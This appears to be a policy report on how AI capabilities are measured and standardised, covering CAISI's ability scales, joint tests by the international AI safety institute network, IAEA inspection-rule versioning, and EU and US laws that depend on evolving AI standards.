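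CAISI converts abilities into points, and in the May report every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that DeepSeek V4 solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio probably lies between about 10 and 16.

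Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by 10. By that definition, a 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14. The "triple" in May was probably rounded, since two equal steps that together multiply the odds by 10 must each multiply them by 3.16. The difference is minor here, changing the 58% in the example to 61%. But it would matter to a company whose score was close to a legal limit, so a standard would have to state the conversion exactly.

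The ratio of 12.5 compares the two models' odds of success on a single task. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 gets 12.5 times as much done, or that the odds differ by that much across a whole benchmark. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard cyber puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 about 32%, an odds ratio of only about 5. The ratio is smaller because benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail, which brings their average scores closer together.

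The British institute's time horizon uses the same curve, but its measure of difficulty is the time a human expert would need. CAISI estimates difficulty from the models' results. The British figure is easier for a minister to understand because two hours of expert work, unlike a score of 800 points, has a meaning outside the test. CAISI's approach avoids the cost of timing people and the assumption that the tasks that take people longest are hardest for models. In an analysis of science questions, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for 22 models.

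### Replacing a benchmark without losing the trend

Adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Each test therefore has its own zero point, and a score of 800 on one can't be compared with a score on another. To put two tests on the same scale, testers need anchor items, which are questions or models that appear in both.

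Suppose an old benchmark puts model X at 600 points. The testers write a harder benchmark and run X on it. On one new task, X succeeds once in every 11 attempts, which is odds of 1 to 10, so the task must be 400 points above X, at 1,000. A year later model Y succeeds on that task half the time, so Y's ability is also 1,000, 400 points ahead of X, even though Y never took the old benchmark. In practice the testers would use hundreds of tasks and several models, since any one result could be luck.

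CAISI links its tests in this way. Its July analysis covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including six benchmarks from the 2025 DeepSeek report that are now labelled historical. Those six help to place older models on the scale, newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench separate recent models, and models tested on both kinds link the two sets of results. The British institute could extend its own record in the same way when it replaces a set of puzzles.

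An institute has to start a new benchmark while some models still find both it and the old one moderately hard. The information a task gives about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so it peaks at 50% and falls to about a thirteenth of that peak at 98%. Every model in CAISI's July table scored at least 95% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests can no longer rank the leaders with any precision. If an institute waits until then to write a harder benchmark, the new models may solve all the old tasks and the old models may fail all the new ones, which would leave very little to connect the two benchmarks.

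Anchors also have to stay equally hard. If the questions leak into training data, they will be easier for later models, and the scale will overstate those models' ability. CAISI guards against this by including tests such as PortBench, a software benchmark that it built and keeps private. DeepSeek V4 looked about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's set. CAISI had committed to its set before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. Leaked questions could explain part of the difference, but so could DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks that suited its model.

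A task's difficulty also depends on the protocol. In both reports CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for PortBench and the cyber puzzles. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new input token adds 0.23 of a token, and every input token, whether new or reread, adds another 0.02. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and took in 20 million, of which 1 million were new, would use 930,000 of its allowance. The limit is therefore less strict than a comparison with the British figures suggests, but it could still hold back newer models. If CAISI raises the limit, it should treat each task at the higher limit as a new task with its own difficulty, and run some models at both limits as anchors.

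Prompts raise the same problem. When CAISI ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without the prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower.

These details affect the finding that governments care about most, which is how far Chinese models trail American ones. In May CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American leaders. In July it judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from about six months earlier. The two-month difference may not mean that the gap narrowed, because abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 did badly, made up a fifth of the May scale and wasn't included in the July benchmarks. On the eight benchmarks that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was ahead on six, usually by about two percentage points or less. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. It is safer to compare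 the two models by putting both into the July analysis and ignoring the May scores.

### One number for many abilities

Critics of this kind of model usually object that ability isn't a single trait. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 in the May report, 199 points more than DeepSeek V4, so it should have had about three times the odds of success on every task. Yet DeepSeek V4 did slightly better on four of the nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. Opus was well ahead on cyber puzzles, PortBench and abstract reasoning. Some of the small differences may be luck, but the two models plainly have different strengths that an overall score doesn't show.

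Educational researchers had this argument after a British government unit proposed, in the late 1970s, to track school standards with the same one-parameter model. The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected that pupils' abilities vary along more than one dimension, and that some questions become easier relative to others when schools change what they teach. Defenders of the model replied that testers could check each question and remove those that didn't fit. That helps, but in AI testing it may remove the questions that show a new AI model has learned to do something its predecessors couldn't, which is what a safety tester most wants to notice.

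NIST accepts part of the criticism. AI 800-3 recommends a related family of models and acknowledges that they need more assumptions than simple averages do. In return, the models give more precise estimates, and testers can check some of the assumptions against the data. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but neither report gives figures for how well it predicts. In May CAISI promised a fuller account of the method "in the near future", but NIST's news list for the institute still didn't show one in late November.

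A more flexible version would let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. It would also need more data, and 35 models is a small sample, especially when several come from the same company and probably share training methods, so CAISI's caution about adding parameters is reasonable. CAISI instead dealt with the main problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks in July. On that scale GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in cyber-attack than in general ability. A government worried about hacking should use the cyber scale, and a threshold for cyber risk should never refer to the overall score.

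CAISI also used the method to estimate the 32% for the full set of cyber puzzles from DeepSeek V4's results on only some of them. This saves money, but it assumes that the puzzles that are hard for other models are also hard for DeepSeek V4. The report labels the figure an estimate, and anyone who copies it into another document should keep that label.

### Standards due by 31 January 2027

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, dates from the same day as the renaming order. President Trump announced it after meeting executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The administration's AI task force has since set 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, the checks a company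 runs on its own work.

It isn't clear who will write them. CAISI would be a natural choice, because its tasks include helping industry with voluntary standards, but NIST doesn't mention the Accord in its description of those tasks. The task force could write them itself or leave the work to the companies.

The deadline makes NIST's normal process difficult to follow. The new standards are due only four months after the Accord, and NIST's recent drafts have had comment periods of 60 or 90 days. Comments on the uplift draft close three weeks after the deadline, so the standards can't draw on a finished version of it. Whoever writes them will probably have to keep them general, borrow from existing company policies or skip most of the consultation.

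The arrangements for revising the standards are as unclear as their authorship. A hurried first version would be tolerable if companies and auditors knew when the next one was coming. An auditor who starts work in January needs to know which version applies, how much notice there will be of a change, and whether a company that passed under the first version has to be checked again under the second.

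## The international network of institutes and the early nuclear safeguards rules

A government that relies on another country's tests can't control when those tests change. The AI safety institutes have tried to reduce this problem through their international network, which runs joint tests and publishes shared advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, has dealt with a similar problem since 1961. Its agreements bind each country to the version of the inspection rules it accepted, whereas members of the AI network can follow or ignore the network's advice.

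### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to learn how to test a model jointly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of the benchmarks were probably saturated. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute scored the model at 96.4% and Singapore's at 89.9%. After comparing code and transcripts, the testers found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes in Singapore's first run had come from the way the test was run.

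The results also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The American testers had let the model reason in writing before it answered, and they had spent longer improving the prompt. The difference this time came from how much help each institute chose to give the model, not from a bug. As one remedy, the institutes tried reporting the spread of results across different approaches.

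The second joint test, in February 2025, covered two models (Mistral Large and Gemma 2) and ten languages, including English, French, Farsi and Telugu. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on all the prompting methods for the cyber-security part before they started, which saved them time reviewing the results. In the other part, Singapore's institute tested whether the models would refuse harmful requests in each language. A third model judged the answers, and staff at the institutes who knew the languages checked its judgements.

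*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human checkers disagreed with the judging model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. People also need to agree on what counts as harmful, which can depend on the country. The Canadian staff who checked the Cantonese answers pointed out that one prompt about copyright made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright there since 2016.

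The third test, in July 2025, was about agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another, on cyber-attacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes that came from the previous round. The members used two judging models instead of one, and they kept the models' verdicts separate from the human checkers' sheets so that the checkers would not be influenced. They also had to rewrite the judging instructions partway through, because the first version described only ways to fail.

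These changes improved the test but made it harder to compare with the second one. The agents behaved safely in at most 60% to 70% of cases for any combination of model and risk, compared with up to 99% in the earlier test of chatbots. The models, tasks and risks had all changed, so the members concluded only that agents might be harder to make safe. Each score also came from a single run of 156 tasks per language, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from chance alone.

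The members missed an opportunity to link the two rounds. Both used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, which could have supplied anchor items. But the members replaced a limit of 100 messages with one of 2.5 million tokens, changed the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and didn't name the models in the later test. Running Mistral Large again with the old settings would have cost little and shown how much the new settings mattered.

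The third test also produced a finding that soon went out of date. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly improved the cyber results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* advised testers to set the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, and warned that more capable models might need more. By the following March, the British institute's tests had shown that newer models did need more. Testers who had copied the exercise's limit instead of following its advice would have underestimated those models.

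### Who can repeat the tests

A partner can rely on a changing test more safely if it can run both the old and new versions itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of their own in at least one exercise, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

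Kenya's role did grow. In the second test its staff checked answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own system. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya had reason to want control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues caution that a role missing from the records may still have existed, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise. Even so, if Singapore changes its scoring system, Kenya may be unable to check independently how the change affected its results.

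The United States helped to lead the first test but didn't participate in the third, though the others used its version of Cybench. The network has published no larger exercise since. Singapore and South Korea have run a smaller one on how agents handle sensitive data in routine work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes it as a response to problems that the third test exposed. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent and on the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether that affected the findings. This is a good way to find out which differences between testers matter, and it is practical for two institutes, though it might not be for ten.

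### Same scoring, different prompts

In December 2025 the network met in San Diego and took its present name, which replaced "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The following February it published a list of points its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, these points included setting clear objectives before testing, reporting methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, estimating uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. The members hadn't settled what evaluators with little money should do first, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a complete AI product as well as the model inside it. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be. A fixed template makes reports easy to compare, but it may have no place for the results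 of a new kind of test.

These points were too general to help a tester decide what to do when two models need different prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave more specific guidance in its first best practice document, from July 2026. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts and settings to vary with what the tester wants to know.

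Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two models works better with the standard instructions its staff already use. The tester should give both models those instructions, even if one model would do better with different ones. But if a security agency wants to know the most each model could do for a skilled attacker, the tester should look for the best prompt for each. The two tests could rank the models differently, and both rankings could be right.

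The rule clarifies what happened in the first joint test. The three institutes extracted answers on GSM8K in different ways, which was a scoring fault, so they were right to remove the differences. They had also chosen different prompts for SQuAD2.0, and whether that was a fault depended on a purpose they hadn't agreed on in advance.

Adapting prompts to each model makes the final score less precise, though, because some questions must be set aside for tuning. As a rule of thumb, the network recommends using about 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the prompts and only the rest for the final score, so that the tuning doesn't inflate it. The test on agents had 156 tasks per language, so this split would leave 31 to 47 for the final score. If a model solved half of them, the margin of error would be roughly 14 to 18 percentage points. With Cybench's 40 puzzles, only 8 to 12 would remain.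 Testers who want to adapt prompts well to each model and still get precise results will need many more tasks than the joint tests used.

Keeping the scoring the same is also hard. The copyright prompt suggests that a shared rule might need local exceptions, and testers sometimes discover during a test that their rule is wrong, as they did in July 2025. They can then apply the corrected rule to every model's saved answers. The network tells evaluators to keep full records of what models wrote and how the graders judged it, which makes rescoring possible. A partner government would need access to those records, or at least a promise that the tester will rescore old results if the rule changes.

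Some of the records can't be public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends openness by default but would withhold dangerous material and a large share of the test questions, since developers could train on them. It suggests that evaluators could privately share methods for defeating a model's safeguards with trusted bodies such as the network's members. The ministry also warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game the tests. A private exchange between governments would let partners check a result without publishing the test, but companies and courts outside the exchange would still have to trust those governments.

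The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only part of the institutes' work. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards and studies of how much AI helps people. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Guidance on testing complete products may take longer. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for shared reporting standards because results from one product are hard to compare with results from another. For example, a customer-service chatbot fails if it invents a refund policy, but a tool that summarises medical notes has no equivalent failure.

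### Advice that rests on a draft

The network's document takes its three principles for test design (comparability, realism and cost control) from NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on benchmarks. It also refers readers to that draft for more detail on choosing benchmarks, adapting prompts and writing code, and links to the January 2026 version.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the members' February agreement as a "preliminary consensus" that reflected American work, including this draft. It also said the American institute would use the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The institute's partners may share those aims, but they don't decide when NIST revises the draft or whether NIST finishes it.

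If NIST publishes a new version, the network's links will presumably still lead to the old one. An evaluator in Nairobi who follows the network's advice could use the January text while one in Washington uses the revision, and both could truthfully claim to have followed NIST AI 800-2. The American institute belongs to the network and can warn the others, so the risk is manageable. But the network would have to update its own document each time, and it hasn't said how often it will.

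The network recommends that people who write evaluation code use three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0. A change to the first number means a significant change in design, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Test records should include the version. Readers can then see what kind of change to expect, but not how far scores will move. Singapore's bug fix to its GSM8K test raised the score by 6.3 percentage points. A tester should therefore publish how much scores changed on a few models along with the new version number.

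The network's best practice document has no version number, but some network members number their guides. The Japanese institute published guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in September 2024 and issued version 1.10 of both in March 2025. The new evaluation guide covered models that handle images as well as text more fully, and the red-teaming guide added practical detail on running an exercise. A company that had built its checks on version 1.00 could therefore keep most of them and add to them.

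Singapore numbers its guides too. The network cites version 1.0 of Singapore's *Starter Kit* for testing applications and refers readers to particular sections, which works only while the section numbers stay the same. It also cites version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for governing AI agents, dated 20 May 2026, but says it consulted the text on 27 March. At least one of those details must be wrong, so a reader can't be sure which version the network used. Such an error would matter more in a contract or a court case than in a bibliography.

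### Inspection rules that countries accepted one version at a time

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved its first inspection rules in January 1961, and the agency published them as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26). They covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. Generating 200 megawatts of electricity takes a reactor with a heat output of about 600 megawatts, so the rules suited research reactors and left out most commercial power stations. India and the Soviet Union had objected to the inspection system, and starting with small reactors made it easier for the other members to agree.

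The board then added one kind of plant at a time.

| Document | Year | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat |
| INFCIRC/26/Add.1 | 1964 | Larger reactors |
| INFCIRC/66 | 1965 | A rewritten system that replaced the earlier rules |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.1 | 1966 | Added plants that extract plutonium from used fuel |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 | 1968 | Added plants that convert nuclear material and make fuel |
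| INFCIRC/153 | 1972 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities |
| INFCIRC/540, the Additional Protocol | 1997 | Wider information and access, to help find undeclared work |

The board changed the rules four times in the seven years after 1961, which is fast for international rules. It could move that quickly because a new version didn't bind anyone by itself. Under INFCIRC/66, a provision became legally binding only when a country signed an agreement with the IAEA, and only as far as the agreement incorporated it. A country that had accepted the 1961 rules for a research reactor didn't automatically come under the 1965 rules. Agreements from this period commonly provided for an update if the governments concerned asked for one, so the decision stayed with the countries under inspection.

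Under this arrangement, a country could buy a foreign reactor, accept inspections of that reactor and its fuel, and be sure that inspectors wouldn't later claim a right to visit the rest of its nuclear programme. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1963, and the inspections became routine before anyone asked countries to accept them across their whole nuclear programmes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. A committee open to all IAEA members spent most of a year drafting the model agreement for these inspections, INFCIRC/153. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, worried about the cost of inspections and the loss of commercial secrets, and the final text put tighter limits on inspectors' work at each site.

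The limits show that the newer version wasn't stricter in every way. INFCIRC/66 set the maximum number of routine inspections by the amount of nuclear material at a plant. Above 60 "effective kilograms", a measure that counts each kilogram of plutonium as one, inspectors had a right of access at all times. A large power reactor can produce more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it was well above that level. INFCIRC/153 instead allowed one-sixth of an inspector's year per reactor. It defined a year as 300 days of inspection, so the limit was 50 days. For plants handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum was

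days per year = 30 × √E

where E is the amount of material in effective kilograms, with a minimum allowance of 450 days. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 days of inspection a year, and one with four times as much could receive only twice as many. Governments accepted inspections of everything they declared, and in exchange they got a predictable limit on how much inspection there would be.

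By the mid-2020s around 180 countries had agreements of the INFCIRC/153 type. For most countries that had signed earlier agreements, the new one suspended and replaced the old inspections. This is the strongest evidence that the step-by-step approach worked, though countries probably signed more because of the treaty itself, and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union to join it, than because of how the agreements were drafted.

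### What the old agreements left out

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the IAEA still inspects them under agreements based on INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, a text from 1968. These agreements cover particular plants and materials. In Israel, inspectors can visit a small research reactor at Soreq but not the much larger one at Dimona, which outside experts believe made the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons. Under a 2006 plan, India offered 14 of its 22 power reactors for inspection. The resulting agreement took effect in 2009 and was still based on the 1968 text.

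Even the full agreements had a serious gap, because routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 concentrated on the material a country had declared, at agreed points in its plants. Iraq had accepted such an agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha site. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself.

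In 1995, the IAEA adopted the changes it could make under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors already had a right to visit. For wider powers, such as access to sites where a country had declared no nuclear material, it drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country had to accept separately. By the end of 2010, the protocol was in force in 104 countries. In the mid-2020s, around 45 countries still had a full agreement without the protocol. Brazil, which enriches uranium, had not signed it by 2024.

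The delay was harmful because a government with something to hide has the most reason to stay on the old rules. Many others stayed for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff or resentment that countries with nuclear weapons face fewer inspections, so refusing the protocol doesn't prove that a country is hiding something. But if every country may keep the old rules, the gaps are likely to last longest in some of the places where inspectors most want to close them.

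Countries have also disagreed about which version applies. Under the arrangements that Iran accepted in 1976, it had to describe a new nuclear plant to the IAEA at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA began asking countries to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the change in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the 1976 version. In 2009 it revealed that it was building an enrichment plant near the city of Qom. The IAEA maintained that Iran couldn't withdraw its acceptance alone, while Iran argued that it had broken no rule. Each side could cite a dated text, so the dispute was about whether Iran needed the IAEA's consent to change versions. A country therefore has to be clear about how it can leave a version, as well as which version it has accepted.

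### Binding rules and voluntary advice

The nuclear agreements and the AI network's advice have almost opposite weaknesses. Anyone can look up which inspection rules a country has accepted, but moving every country to a better version takes decades. The network can replace its document whenever its ten members agree, without any parliament ratifying the change. But nobody formally accepts the document, so a government that receives a test result can't assume that the tester followed it, or complain if the tester didn't.

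AI institutes shouldn't copy the nuclear system's pace. Thirteen years after the Additional Protocol appeared, many countries still hadn't adopted it, whereas some of the institutes' tests have lasted less than a year. The institutes also have less need for national consent, because the network's advice covers how to run tests and gives foreign inspectors no right of entry. An institute that adopts a better method improves its own work, so it has less reason to resist change than a country facing tougher inspections.

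The companies whose models they test are more like the inspected countries. If a company could insist on the protocol it first agreed to, it might keep one that allowed too few tokens to measure what its models can do. An agreement on access should therefore set the terms a company needs in order to plan, such as the length of the tests and the protection of its secrets, and leave the tasks and computing budget to the institute.

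The IAEA's reforms after Iraq are probably the most useful precedent. The agency made the changes that its existing powers allowed and asked for consent only where it needed new powers. The network could similarly let members update tasks and prompts freely, provided they report the version, and ask all ten to agree before it changes a shared scoring rule. When a scoring rule does change, members could score the same saved answers under both versions for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and then retire the old one. The early nuclear agreements set no such expiry date for old versions, which is partly why rules from 1968 are still in use.

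## Laws that depend on unfinished AI standards

The AI network's advice and NIST's drafts are not binding, but legislators have begun to write laws that rely on such documents, sometimes before the documents exist. The European Union postponed the central part of its AI Act largely because the standards were late. In the United States, some state laws protect companies that follow a NIST framework, but a company may not know which version it has to follow.

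### How a European standard protects a company

The AI Act of 2024 sets some of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems help make decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or policing. Others are safety parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", among other things, but the Act leaves others to work out how to measure accuracy and how much is enough.

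Harmonised standards are meant to fill in these details. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard for a particular legal requirement. Once their members agree on a text, the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity: the authorities must assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may instead meet the law in its own way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough.

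The presumption of conformity applies to a particular edition of a standard, identified by its year. When a new edition replaces an old one, the Commission normally sets a later date on which the old one stops giving the presumption. Companies can use either edition until then, which gives them time to adjust.

Standards also affect who checks the product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed the standards for that product. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed either standards that cover all the AI requirements or the Commission's substitute rules. If neither exists, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

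### Standards that missed their deadlines

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and accuracy. The first deadline was 30 April 2025. The Commission later moved it to the end of August, and the two bodies missed that date as well.

Delegates from more than 30 countries had to agree on how to test AI systems while specialists were still working out the methods. In October 2025 the two standards bodies decided that a draft that passed its first vote could skip the final one. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This is the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, and it came almost 18 months after the original deadline.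 It covers how a company organises its work, so a company that follows it still needs to know how to measure its system's accuracy.

By then the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Duties for systems that make decisions about people moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how legislators separated these amendments from a larger package so that they would take effect in time. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

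The Commission originally proposed that the duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other help were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states kept only the final dates. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* stresses that these dates are unconditional. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, and nobody can postpone the law by writing standards slowly. But if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to meet the duties without the detail those standards were meant to provide.

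The delay also rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare. They got another 16 months, while competitors that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from the effort. Both groups will probably take the next deadline a little less seriously. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. The criticism is fair about the dates, but enforcing the duties on schedule would have been hardest on small companies, which are least able to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means.

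When standards are late, the Commission can instead write "common specifications" that give the same presumption. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's national trade board, Kommerskollegium, describes how several EU laws have already used them because companies faced uncertainty and higher costs. According to the 2026 amendments, common specifications for AI were also late. To write them, the Commission would have had to settle the same technical questions with fewer experts.

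Whether a company has obeyed a public law can depend on a private standard, so outsiders have an interest in how the standard's drafters make decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) dates from late November, when much of the drafting should already have been over. The Commission also wants to change how Europe makes standards in general. It planned to propose new rules by the end of September 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*.

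### Products already on sale

Under the amendments, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Grandfathering works well for lifts, whose designs may stay the same for years, but it suits AI poorly. A company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for as long as it left the design alone. If it later rebuilt the tool because it was unfair to older applicants, that might count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once. The rule gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and to put off improving them afterwards. Customers may reduce this effect by refusing to buy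 software that never improves.

### A code that requires the state of the art

For general-purpose models, the kind that the safety institutes test, the EU's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Thirteen independent experts led the work, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. They began in September 2024 and went through three drafts before the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks late, but three weeks before the legal duties for these models began. Most large developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

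That chapter requires developers of the most capable models to test for four dangers: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyber-attack, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and testers must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

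The code requires tests that are "at least state-of-the-art", without naming tasks or computing budgets. A developer's duty therefore changes as testing improves, without an amendment, which keeps the code from locking in an obsolete test. When the code came out, a developer could reasonably have allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, but after the British institute's work on larger budgets, that limit would hardly have counted as state of the art.

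But it is unclear exactly when the old limit stopped being acceptable. It might have been in March 2026, when the institute first published its results, or some months later, once other testers had time to adapt. A dated standard would fix the date, whereas a developer under the code has to guess and may learn the answer only during an investigation.

The code also gives developers weaker protection than a standard. The European Union noted in the 2026 amendments that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Developers can use a code that the Commission has judged adequate to show that they comply, but only until a harmonised standard exists. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to give this code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The Commission must instead monitor how well codes work and publish its assessment. The Act sets no fixed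 date for revising codes. The AI Office is to encourage revision "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge.

In the meantime, the Commission can clarify the code without reopening it. One commitment requires developers to decide who in the company is responsible for managing serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses what this means, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. By then, companies had been working under the commitment for over a year. The checklist doesn't amend the code, but a company that ignores it may struggle to persuade an inspector that its own arrangements are adequate. Issuing guidance like this is quick, but it can be as disruptive as a revision if companies get no time to adjust.

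Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, test models itself and order changes, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that campaign groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. The first formal decision on a developer's tests will matter more than the questioning, because it will give other companies an example of what counts as state of the art.

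### Which version American laws mean

American legislators have mostly referred to existing documents, mainly NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 on how an organisation should find and reduce the risks of its AI systems. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The laws differ in how they specify which version applies.

| Law | Words that identify the standard | Status in December 2026 |
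|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | "the latest version" of NIST's framework, or a comparable one | Court order blocked enforcement in April; repeal takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 act | None | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
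| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
| Federal regulations that incorporate a document | The approved edition only (1 CFR 51.1) | In force |

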